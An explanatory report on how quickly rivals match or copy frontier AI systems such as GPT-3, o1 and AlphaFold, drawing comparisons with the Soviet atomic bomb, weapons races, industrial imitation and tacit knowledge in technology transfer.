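# How quickly rivals replicate frontier AI capabilities once a direction is known

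## What counts as replicating an AI capability?

The frontier of artificial intelligence is the highest capability that any developer has publicly shown by a given date. A few companies work at the frontier or close behind it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The first developer to reach a capability is the leader, one that reaches it later is a follower, and the lag is the time between the two. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rivals have usually caught up within months. But "catching up" can mean several things, and the lag in one well-known case is either one month or seven, depending on the definition.

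### How developers build a model, and what a follower needs

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters (or weights), billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right fragment more likely. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is a poor assistant. To make it usable, developers train it further with examples of good answers, human ratings and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through long chains of steps before it answers.

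According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, AI companies spend most of their compute (the calculation used to train, test or run models) on experiments rather than on the finished model. An experiment might test, for instance, whether a new algorithm still works at larger scale. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Ben Cottier carried out in 2022, estimates that the final training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost about $12 million in compute. Including trial and error and preliminary experiments, it estimates a total cost of roughly $49 million, with a 90% interval of $15 million to $130 million.

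A follower has to get hold of five things:

- **The idea.** The direction is the knowledge that a particular approach produces a particular capability. A leader's demonstration also serves as an existence proof: it tells rivals that the thing can be done, even if the method stays secret. Rethink Priorities found that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3. They lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful and that scaling would pay off so predictably.
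- **The recipe.** This covers the architecture, the settings, the mix of data and the order of training steps. Some of it appears in papers. Some is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or from colleagues and which no document captures. Full disclosure of the numerical settings for a GPT-3-like model would, on Cottier's estimate, save a replicator only about 8% of the compute bill.
- **Data.** GPT-3's unprocessed training text cost perhaps $660,000 to produce, a small fraction of the compute. A follower can also train on the outputs of the leader's model, which the field calls distillation.
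- **Compute.** This was the main obstacle in the GPT-3 cases. Better algorithms can stand in for some of it, so analysts often speak of effective compute: compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.
- **People.** Cottier put the minimum at a core team with two years of collective experience in training models of a billion parameters or more, including the debugging that goes wrong at that scale.

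Money and skill partly substitute for each other. Replicating GPT-3 in 2022 with a compute budget of about $2 million would have required talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, a team of four with the right experience could have done it, because they could afford more failed attempts. These figures are rough and specific to 2022, but the trade-off is probably general.

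Training time also limits how quickly a follower can catch up. Epoch AI points out that a follower who fully understood a new model on its release day would still have to train its own, which might take three months, and the leader would advance further in that time.

### Four events under one name

People say that a rival has "replicated" a model when any of four different things has happened.

In the strictest sense, replicating a capability means rebuilding the same system. Cottier's definition for Rethink Priorities requires an identical architecture, training from scratch, and scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks (standard tests for models), though Cottier concedes that the 2% is somewhat arbitrary. This report uses a slightly looser definition, which is rebuilding a system by following what is known of how it was made. By either definition, the first successful replication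 of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, which only just qualified and came 23 months after GPT-3.

A rival had matched GPT-3 long before that, if matching means reaching the same measured capability by any route. DeepMind finished Gopher, a better model, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. DeepMind made relatively small changes to existing methods rather than copying GPT-3, and in principle a follower can match a leader by discovering the same thing independently. The lag for GPT-3 is therefore 7 months if matching counts as replication, or 23 if only copying does. DeepMind did not publish its paper on Gopher until December 2021, so anyone going by the public record would have counted 19 months for the match.

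Matching is usually more relevant to questions of competition or danger, since a rival's customers and victims have little reason to care whether its architecture is the same as the original's. Replication is better evidence of how much published methods help.

When a rival matches a capability, one more company has it, whereas an open-weight release makes it available to everyone. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* defines such a release as one in which the developer makes the model's core parameters public, so that anyone can download and run it. An open-weight release can come long after the first match. Rethink Priorities counted nine GPT-3-like models before OPT-175B whose developers had not widely released the weights. Even OPT-175B went only to researchers Meta approved, and Cottier estimates that there were hundreds to thousands of them.

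The capability then has to become cheap. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, VentureBeat reported that it charged $0.55 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $2.19 per million output tokens, about 27 times less than the $15 and $60 OpenAI charged for o1. Prices don't necessarily reflect costs, since a newcomer may accept thin margins, but the broader trend is also downward. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. It also found that by August 2025 a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag in real use may be longer, Epoch AI adds, because developers more often tune small models to particular benchmarks.

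R1 is a confusing case precisely because DeepSeek announced a match, an open-weight release and a price cut on the same day.

### A worked example

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI (2024) released o1-preview, the first of a series of models built to spend more time thinking before they respond. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), a research post published the same day, described o1-preview as an early version of o1 and named large-scale reinforcement learning as the method. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek (2025) released R1 with open weights and a technical report, claiming performance on par with o1.

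Adding the 18 days left in September, 31 in October, 30 in November, 31 in December and 20 in January gives 130 days, or 4.3 months.

Whether R1 had in fact matched anything is a separate matter, and it takes a common scale to settle. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number per model, allowing for how hard each benchmark is. In figures that Epoch AI published in 2026, R1 stands above o1-preview but below the version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December 2024, the model with which DeepSeek had claimed parity. Changing the leader's model, or the kind of follower, changes the lag:

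| Leader's model (ECI) | Follower's model (ECI) | Lag | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 Sep 2024 (136.0) | DeepSeek-R1, 20 Jan 2025 (139.9) | 130 days | An open-weight model passed the first reasoning model |
| o1, 17 Dec 2024 (142.8) | DeepSeek-R1, 20 Jan 2025 (139.9) | 34 days | Parity by DeepSeek's account, not on the index |
| o1, 17 Dec 2024 (142.8) | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 Mar 2025 (145.1) | 98 days | A rival passed o1 and kept its weights private |
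| o1, 17 Dec 2024 (142.8) | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, 25 Jul 2025 (145.8) | 220 days at most | An open-weight model passed o1; another may have done so sooner |

The index's intervals for R1 (137.4 to 145.2) and o1 (139.8 to 148.7) overlap, so DeepSeek's claim of parity could be right. The 130-day figure is more reliable, but it counts from a preview that OpenAI had already improved on by the time R1 appeared.

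### Looking backward and looking forward

There are two ways to measure how far behind followers are. The backward-looking measure is the age of the capability level they have just reached. By this measure, R1 was at most 130 days behind in January 2025, because it had passed o1-preview, and at least 34 days behind on the index, because it had not reached o1. Developers release models in jumps, so the data often allow only a range like this.

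The forward-looking question is when followers will match today's best model. When R1 was released, o1 topped Epoch AI's record of frontier models, and nobody could yet know when an open-weight model would equal it. One had done so by July 2025, about six months after R1's release.

Backward-looking and forward-looking estimates of a lag can differ widely. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) estimated both for Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July 2026. Looking backward, K3's preliminary ECI score fell between those of two American models, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The forward-looking estimate was for matching Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had launched in April 2026. If Chinese models stayed on their trend line, they would reach that level in March 2027, a lag of about 11 months, with a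 range of roughly 9 to 14. This figure is uncertain because Mythos Preview's score was itself an estimate converted from another scale. The two lags are consistent, since a leader that speeds up leaves followers further behind its newest model even while they keep reaching its older ones on schedule.

Most published lags are backward-looking, including Epoch AI's average of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. This is sensible, because a backward-looking lag can be measured, while a forward-looking one has to be forecast. But the backward-looking lag can't simply be used as the forecast. Averaging the gaps that followers have already closed doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves out every gap still open, and longer gaps are more likely to still be open.

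### The argument from past cases

A forecast of the next lag usually rests on precedent. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead, others work out the key advances, replicate them and close the gap, and concludes: "It's just a question of how long it takes." Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. After earlier breakthroughs, followers reached the leader's level in so many months.
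2. The next capability resembles the earlier ones in whatever determined those lags.
3. So followers will probably reach the next one in a similar number of months.

Step 1 is a matter of record, as long as it sticks to one kind of event. The number of months a rival took to match the scores doesn't show when the capability will be cheap. Step 2 is the premise that can fail. When DeepSeek set out to match o1, OpenAI was already selling access to o1-preview and had named the general method, and the training was within DeepSeek's means. A leader might instead keep its best model to itself, or use it to speed up its own research, and Epoch AI raises both possibilities. Precedent alone doesn't show how much of the past lag depended on conditions like those DeepSeek had.

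### What hangs on the answer

How long a lead appears to last depends on what counts as replication. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted his estimate with Moonshot's release, ten weeks later, of a model that rivalled the best public American ones on key benchmarks. But scaling01 noticed that none of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported tested cyber capabilities, which weakens the comparison. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities, which is within Amodei's range.

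Defenders can use the lag to prepare. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls it an "adaptation buffer": the window between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. She wants society to use that window to build resilience, because she thinks it will close whatever governments do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also urges more attention to adaptation, alongside measures that act on the capabilities themselves. For this purpose, a capability counts as replicated once it is openly released or cheap to access, so a defender who planned around the date a rival first matched it would underestimate the time available, though that time is still limited. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, published but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks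 at roughly $1,000 each.

The lag also affects how much one developer can slow the spread of a capability by holding back its research. Rethink Priorities estimates that if the papers on GPT-3 and its scaling behaviour had never been published, another developer would have made the same discovery in about six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by about nine, both partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks both delays slowed the spread significantly, but did not estimate by how much.

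## How quickly did rivals copy earlier technologies?

### The atomic bomb

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union exploded its first on 29 August 1949, just over 49 months later. The Soviet effort to catch up is the most common comparison for a race in AI. It is unusually well documented because American officials and scientists tried to forecast the lag and recorded their reasoning.

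Building a fission bomb takes uranium ore, a plant that turns the ore into fissile material, and a design. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that fissions easily, and isolating it requires an enormous factory. A reactor can instead convert some of the remaining uranium into plutonium. The design has to bring the fissile material together fast enough to explode, either by firing one piece into another (a gun design) or by squeezing a ball of plutonium with conventional explosives (implosion).

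In a memorandum dated 30 September 1944, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and his colleague James Conant tried to convince their superiors that an American monopoly on the atomic bomb wouldn't last (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, they thought the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years, whereas General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, thought it would take them twenty. In June 1945, five weeks before the Trinity test, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues 1945) that other nations might take three or four years after a first demonstration to overcome the American head start, or eight or ten years to draw level if the Americans kept working intensively.

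Many more forecasts followed. The ones below come from those documents, Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and a CIA history, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005).

| Forecaster | When | Years to a Soviet bomb | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | Sep 1944 | 3 to 4 | 1947–48 |
| Franck committee | Jun 1945 | 3 to 4 after a demonstration | Aug 1948–Aug 1949 |
| Groves, to the War Department | Sep 1945 | 7 to 10 at a peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
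| Leo Szilard, physicist, to Congress | Oct 1945 | 6 | 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | Nov 1945 | 15 to 20, if in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 | 1951 |
| CIA | Jul 1948 | 5 (most probable) | mid-1953 |

The Franck committee came closest. Its forecast of four years, counted from Hiroshima, ended on 6 August 1949, 23 days before the Soviet test. This isn't strong evidence of skill, because guesses ranged from two years to twenty to never, so somebody was likely to be right. Szilard, a committee member, had also moved to six years by October. It isn't clear what the committee meant by "overcome our present head start", and Gordin thinks most of the forecasts had this problem. He notes that "five years" might refer to a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, and that people who said five years in 1945 were still saying it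 in 1949.

Gordin also observes that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer and less accurate estimates. Groves was confident partly because the trust through which he bought ore controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, which he kept secret. The Franck committee had already considered this barrier and dismissed it, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and they thought the chance that it held no large uranium deposits was too small to rely on. Steury recounts that the Soviets were mining usable ore in the Urals by 1946.

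### What shortened the Soviet programme, and what didn't

Steury lists four Soviet advantages that the CIA's analysts failed to allow for: information the Americans made public after the war, espionage, German scientists, and the certainty that a bomb could be made to work.

The main public source was the Smyth Report, the US government's official account of the Manhattan Project, released on 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, described the different ways to produce fissile material and showed that several had succeeded, but left out how to construct the bomb. A rival could use the report to choose a production method without first funding all of them, though it would still have to work out how to build the plant.

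Espionage supplied much of what Smyth had withheld. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was largely a copy of it. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. Groves knew more than anyone about Soviet spying on his project, but Gordin finds no sign that he considered it in his forecasts.

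Neither source could supply plutonium. In Gordin's account, the main obstacles were the ones Groves had named, not the physics, which Soviet physicists had started on in the middle of the war. The Soviets had too little uranium, a ruined heavy industry and a civilian economy that needed the same resources. Groves underestimated how far Stalin would go to overcome them. Stalin could take resources from the civilian economy, strip factories from Eastern Europe and send prospectors across Central Asia at the same time.

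The stolen American design seems to have helped Soviet production very little. The first American reactor started on 2 December 1942, 957 days before the Trinity test. The first Soviet reactor started in Moscow on 25 December 1946, 978 days before the first Soviet test. The Soviet Union therefore took about as long as the United States to get from a first reactor to a first explosion, even though it had the American design and knew that it worked. One pair of programmes can't establish a rule, especially when one of the countries was recovering from an invasion. Still, Gordin notes that no later country has built a bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project took.

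The CIA's analysts used this method in June 1947. They assumed that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, added the time the Americans had needed from the same point, and got January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. If they had known that the reactor was already five months old, the same calculation would have given August 1949. But they believed that the Soviets lacked uranium ore, so they treated January 1950 as a lower limit and came to regard mid-1953 as the most probable date. They repeated that estimate in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

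The analysts also had indirect evidence against the ore estimate. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity is useful for extracting uranium metal, and the analysts calculated that the shipments could support production of up to 60 tons of uranium a month. They decided that much production was impossible because prewar geological surveys showed too little ore. I find this the most instructive part of the story for anyone who expects a shortage of a key input to hold a follower back.

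 Officials had measured the shortage from the outside, and they trusted the measurement over signs that the follower had found a way round it.

### A bomb designed from the library

In spring 1964, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon without any classified information. This "Nth Country Experiment" tested how far a newcomer could get with public knowledge alone. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, has released the surviving records. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers, but they could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that facial expressions would not give anything away.

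Livermore had expected the work to take a year, but it took about three years and three person-years of labour. The physicists chose an implosion design, partly because it was the more interesting problem, although they thought a gun design would have been much quicker. They finished a draft report in December 1966, and a "hypothetical test" followed in April 1967. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, told them the device would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

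The physicists only designed the bomb, however, and did not produce plutonium, machine parts or detonate anything. An appendix to their report estimated that a 200-megawatt reactor and processing works to make 50 kilograms of plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. The design, by comparison, took only three person-years. The experiment is also weak evidence of what an average team could do, since Frank put all three men in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. Unlike the Los Alamos scientists, they knew that a bomb could be built and had twenty years of published work on explosives and reactors.

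### Races between great powers

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, collected several such races in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asks whether one AI project could gain a decisive lead. His table gives the year in which each country acquired a capability. For the first two countries in each race, the dates are:

| Capability | Leader | Follower | Lag in calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
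| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 1 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 1 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 0 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 1 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 |

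Whole years are a coarse measure of these lags. The first American satellite followed Sputnik by less than four months, and the first American in space followed Yuri Gagarin by 23 days, though on a short flight that did not reach orbit. The lag for the fusion bomb depends on what counts as one. The Soviet device of 1953 drew most of its energy from fission. If only two-stage hydrogen bombs count, the lag was three years, from the first American test in 1952 to the first Soviet test in November 1955.

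Most of the short lags in the table are between programmes that were already running at the same time. The United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik, using rockets it had already been developing. The lags are much longer for countries that started later. China tested a fission bomb in 1964, 19 years after the United States, and first put a person into space in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union. These lags reflect when China chose to start and what it could afford, as well as how hard the work was, so they don't measure how long copying takes.

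### Ordinary industry

Companies copy each other far more often than states race for weapons, so economists can study samples rather than single cases. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) covers 48 new products from American firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% of what the innovator had spent and took about 70% of the time. Rivals had imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years, so patents delayed imitation less than one might expect.

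Individual cases varied widely around the averages. In about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation. Mansfield and his colleagues attributed this largely to know-how that the innovator had gained from long experience with related products and that patents didn't disclose.

Firms find out what a rival is doing faster than they can copy it. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms in 13 industries. Rivals typically learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information about how it worked within about a year of its development. They got this information from staff who changed jobs, from suppliers and customers, at conferences, and by buying products and taking them apart. A year of secrecy is valuable, but it is short compared with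 development, which often took years.

In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry*, Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort (2001) measured how long competitors took to enter the market after the commercial introduction of 46 major product innovations in the United States between 1887 and 1986. The interval fell from almost 33 years around the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced in 1967–86. They link the decline to knowledge and skilled people moving more easily between firms.

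In this study, a firm enters a market when it sells any competing product, even one worse than the leader's, so the trend doesn't show how long entrants took to match the leader's quality. The study also covers products that succeeded well enough to attract competitors, and most of the rivals could hire from the same labour market. The trend is therefore not enough to conclude that everything now gets copied faster.

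### When the instructions aren't enough

Even a follower with every document may lack the leader's tacit knowledge. The leader's staff have learned by trial and error which details matter, often without being able to list them, and a newcomer without contact with them has to repeat much of that trial and error. Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, sociologists of technology quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb*, add that perhaps nobody could write such knowledge down.

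Harry Collins, another sociologist, studied several British laboratories' attempts to build a TEA laser in *The TEA Set* (1974). The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, and it was cheap and simple by the standards of its field. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in 1970. Collins found that no British laboratory succeeded using written sources alone, and that every one that got a laser working had been in contact with people who already had one. Talking to an intermediary who knew the theory but had never built the device wasn't enough, and even contact with a successful builder did not guarantee success.

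In one later case that Collins followed, the length of an electrical lead was important. Builders who copied an existing laser's layout kept the lead short without knowing that it mattered, but someone working from a circuit diagram had no reason to do so. The builders didn't know to write this detail down, so they weren't hiding it.

Scholars disagree about how much nuclear weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that the dependence is strong enough that the world could partly lose the ability to make the weapons. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, people who wanted the bomb back would have to reinvent some of it. As evidence, MacKenzie and Spinardi point to Los Alamos. They recall in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward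 Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

The Nth Country Experiment is some evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge. Livermore cut the three physicists off from its experienced designers, and they still arrived at a plausible design. But Frank himself told audiences that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that understanding was much harder to transfer. These positions are easier to reconcile if tacit knowledge matters less for designing a weapon than for building one, which the experiment didn't include. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists processing plants, materials specialists and institutions able to manage a large construction project among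 the things a nuclear state needs, and a blueprint provides none of them.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) take the argument furthest in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. They argue that weapons have become so complex that followers have largely lost the advantage they were thought to have, which was saving time and money by copying what the leader had to discover. As weapons gain components, those components can interfere with one another in more ways, and solving these problems takes specialised experience that only particular organisations have. A country without a comparable industry may therefore be unable to use plans it has stolen.

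Gilli and Gilli compare two cases. Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made its predecessors obsolete, in December 1906. Germany commissioned its first equivalent, *Nassau*, less than three years later, in October 1909, because its shipyards, steelmakers and gun makers could already do most of what was needed. China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter took much longer. The F-22 entered service in 2005. China's J-20 followed in 2017, after years of reported cyber espionage against American contractors, and Gilli and Gilli still doubted that it was the F-22's equal. Two cases can't prove a historical trend, and outsiders can only estimate how well either aircraft would perform.

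### Jet engines, copied quickly and slowly

In 1946 Britain agreed to sell the Soviet Union a batch of Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines, among the most powerful of their day. Soviet engineers took them apart and put a copy into production. The MiG-15 fighter first flew in December 1947 and later fought in Korea with Soviet-built engines descended from the Nene. The copying took a few years at most. The Soviets had the engines themselves, a wartime-sized aircraft industry and a fairly simple machine to reproduce.

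A modern fighter engine is much harder to copy from a sample. The gas that drives its turbine is hotter than the melting point of the metal blades. The blades survive because manufacturers cast each one as a single crystal, with fine cooling channels inside and a ceramic coating outside. An engineer who cuts one open can measure the channels and analyse the alloy, but can't learn from the blade which temperatures, cooling rates and inspection methods yield thousands of good blades rather than a few. A firm learns those by spoiling many castings.

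China began developing its WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s. It had money, access to foreign engines and, by most accounts, extensive espionage, and it made the work a national priority, but it still lagged for decades. The J-20 fighter used Russian engines when it first flew in January 2011. It later switched to Chinese engines, but these were improved versions of the WS-10 rather than the more powerful engine intended for it. China now makes the engines for its own front-line fighters.

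### What separated fast copying from slow

Followers in both the fast and the slow cases knew the technology was possible, so that knowledge doesn't explain the difference in speed. British laser builders had seen the announcement, and Chinese engineers knew that good jet engines exist. Such knowledge probably helps a follower most before it commits money. The Franck committee hoped to exploit this when it proposed letting other nations enter the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork".

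The fastest followers already had most of what they needed. Germany had the shipyards, and both superpowers had rocket programmes under way before either reached orbit. Where a follower had to create an industry first, as the Soviets did for plutonium and China did for turbine blades, building that industry largely determined how long copying took, and having a copy of the design saved comparatively little time.

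Whether more spending helped also depended on the obstacle. Stalin shortened the wait for uranium and plutonium by spending without restraint. Money would have done little for a laboratory whose TEA laser didn't work, but a visit to someone with a working laser might have solved the problem. Companies that can hire a rival's engineers can get the same kind of help, which may be part of why imitation in ordinary industry takes years rather than decades. States competing over weapons mostly can't hire each other's engineers, although a spy or a captured specialist can partly substitute.

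Finally, followers reached a fixed target much sooner than a moving one. The Soviet Union needed only one working bomb to end the American monopoly, so copying a four-year-old design was enough. The Franck committee expected that drawing even with a leader that kept working would take more than twice as long. A fighter engine has to match the ones opponents fly now, and by the time China could make engines comparable to those it had first set out to match, the Americans were flying better ones.

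## How long did GPT-3, GPT-4 and AlphaFold take to reproduce?

AI developers copy each other under easier conditions than states racing to build weapons. They read the same papers, hire from the same pool of engineers and buy similar chips. Even so, rivals took between four months and almost two years to match five prominent systems. In the table, an "open equivalent" is a matching system whose parameters outsiders could download, sometimes with restrictions.

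| System | What its developer published | First match | First open equivalent | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Oct 2017 | Full method, no code or parameters | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 (6 months) | The same | Compute |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Method and settings, paid access | Gopher, Dec 2020 (7 months; public after 19) | OPT-175B, May 2022 (23 months) | Compute, then expertise |
| AlphaFold 2, Nov 2020 | An outline; paper, code and parameters in July 2021 | RoseTTAFold came close, July 2021 (7 months) | OpenFold, June 2022 (19 months) | Details of the method |
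| GPT-4, Mar 2023 | Test results, paid access | Claude 3 Opus, Mar 2024 (12 months) | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 (16 months) | Compute, and probably undisclosed methods |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Method in outline code; working code in Nov 2024 | HelixFold3, Aug 2024 (4 months) | Boltz-1, Nov 2024 (6 months) | Withheld code |

### A published method for playing Go

AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying any human games. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search procedure explored those suggestions to find better moves. The program played itself millions of times, and training adjusted the network to match what the search found. DeepMind described this method in *Nature* in October 2017, and in December it described AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go.

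Within weeks of the AlphaGo Zero paper, a Belgian programmer, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, published Leela Zero, an open program that followed its method. The program still needed training to play well. DeepMind's strongest version of AlphaGo Zero had played 29 million games against itself in 40 days. Pascutto estimated that recomputing its parameters would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so he asked volunteers to run games on their own computers.

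Facebook's researchers worked from the same papers and had the hardware to train their program, ELF OpenGo, on about 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) for around two weeks. They released it in May 2018. It won all 20 of its games against leading professionals and 198 of 200 against the version of Leela Zero available at the time. DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so nobody could play the two programs against each other. The claim that ELF OpenGo matched AlphaGo Zero rests on both being far stronger than any human.

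The compute requirement then fell quickly. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), David Wu reported that KataGo, an improved version of the same method, surpassed ELF OpenGo's final model after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. Wu estimated that this took about one-fiftieth of the computation.

### Nine case studies around GPT-3

Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities covers nine language models, including GPT-3. A model counted as "GPT-3-like" if it was dense (it used all its parameters for every fragment of text), learned by predicting text, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Seven of the nine qualified, and Cottier included two weaker models because they were interesting for other reasons. The study took about 500 hours and drew on interviews or emails with about 30 experts. Many of its estimates are uncertain by a factor of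 ten, and all nine cases come from one narrow field.

DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Gopher had 280 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and its training used nearly twice as much compute. The seven-month lag resembles the gap between Sputnik and the first American satellite, because in both cases the follower's programme was already running. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up this kind of work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

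People outside DeepMind couldn't see any of this. The first rival model they heard about was HyperCLOVA, which the South Korean company Naver announced a year after GPT-3. Several more followed. Cottier thinks most of these projects began after GPT-3 came out, because a year was more than enough time to build such a model.

In a report for Rethink Priorities, Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that most sped up its rivals, ahead of donated compute and open-source training tools. Interest surged after people began posting on Twitter what they had done with GPT-3, rather than when the paper appeared. Cottier couldn't separate the effect of this excitement from the effect of what researchers at rival laboratories may already have known.

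#### Why an exact copy took 23 months

Meta and EleutherAI, an independent research collective, were the only two teams that explicitly tried to replicate GPT-3. The other teams changed something, such as the model's size or its main language. Cottier suggests they had little reason to make a plain copy, since a new or better result attracts more attention and is easier to publish.

Meta's project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and the paper came out about four months after training ended. Roughly 16 of the 23 months had therefore passed before Meta began, so 23 months is a poor estimate of how long it takes to copy a model like GPT-3, though it is a fair measure of the wait for a copy.

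Waiting also made replication much cheaper. Rethink Priorities estimates that OPT-175B's final training run cost $1.7 million in compute, a seventh of GPT-3's, and that the whole project cost about $6 million. The core team had 11 people, compared with 25 for GPT-3. Meta used a newer Nvidia chip that could be up to six times as efficient as the one OpenAI had used, and it could draw on software and findings that others had published in the meantime. OPT-175B barely counted as a replication because its accuracy was about 2% lower on average across the 14 benchmarks that both developers reported.

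#### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

EleutherAI had much of the knowledge it needed. It took its training settings from the GPT-3 paper, which Cottier estimates saved about a month. The lack of open-source training code delayed it by about two months, and the lack of a large enough dataset and of code to build one delayed it by about four weeks. Getting GPUs was a much bigger problem than these delays.

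CoreWeave, a young cloud-computing company, let EleutherAI use its GPUs for free, partly to test its hardware. But CoreWeave had a limited budget and chips were scarce, so EleutherAI settled for GPT-NeoX-20B, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Sid Black, the project's lead contributor, estimated a 40 to 50% chance that the team already had the skill to build a full-sized model. Cottier thought this was overconfident, because the team never got far enough to encounter the problems that appear at full scale. Still, he thought the team would have had a better than 20% chance of finishing a full-sized model by February 2022 with the necessary compute from the start.

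Across the projects Cottier studied, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81 times. That comparison probably understates how much talent mattered. Few engineers had trained models at this scale, and a team without one couldn't get that experience just by offering a somewhat higher salary. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory told Cottier that universities struggled most to hire engineers who could spread training across many machines. Size alone wasn't enough either. The Chinese model PanGu-alpha had 200 billion parameters but too little training, and Cottier couldn't tell whether its developers had run short of time or money, or had hit a technical fault.

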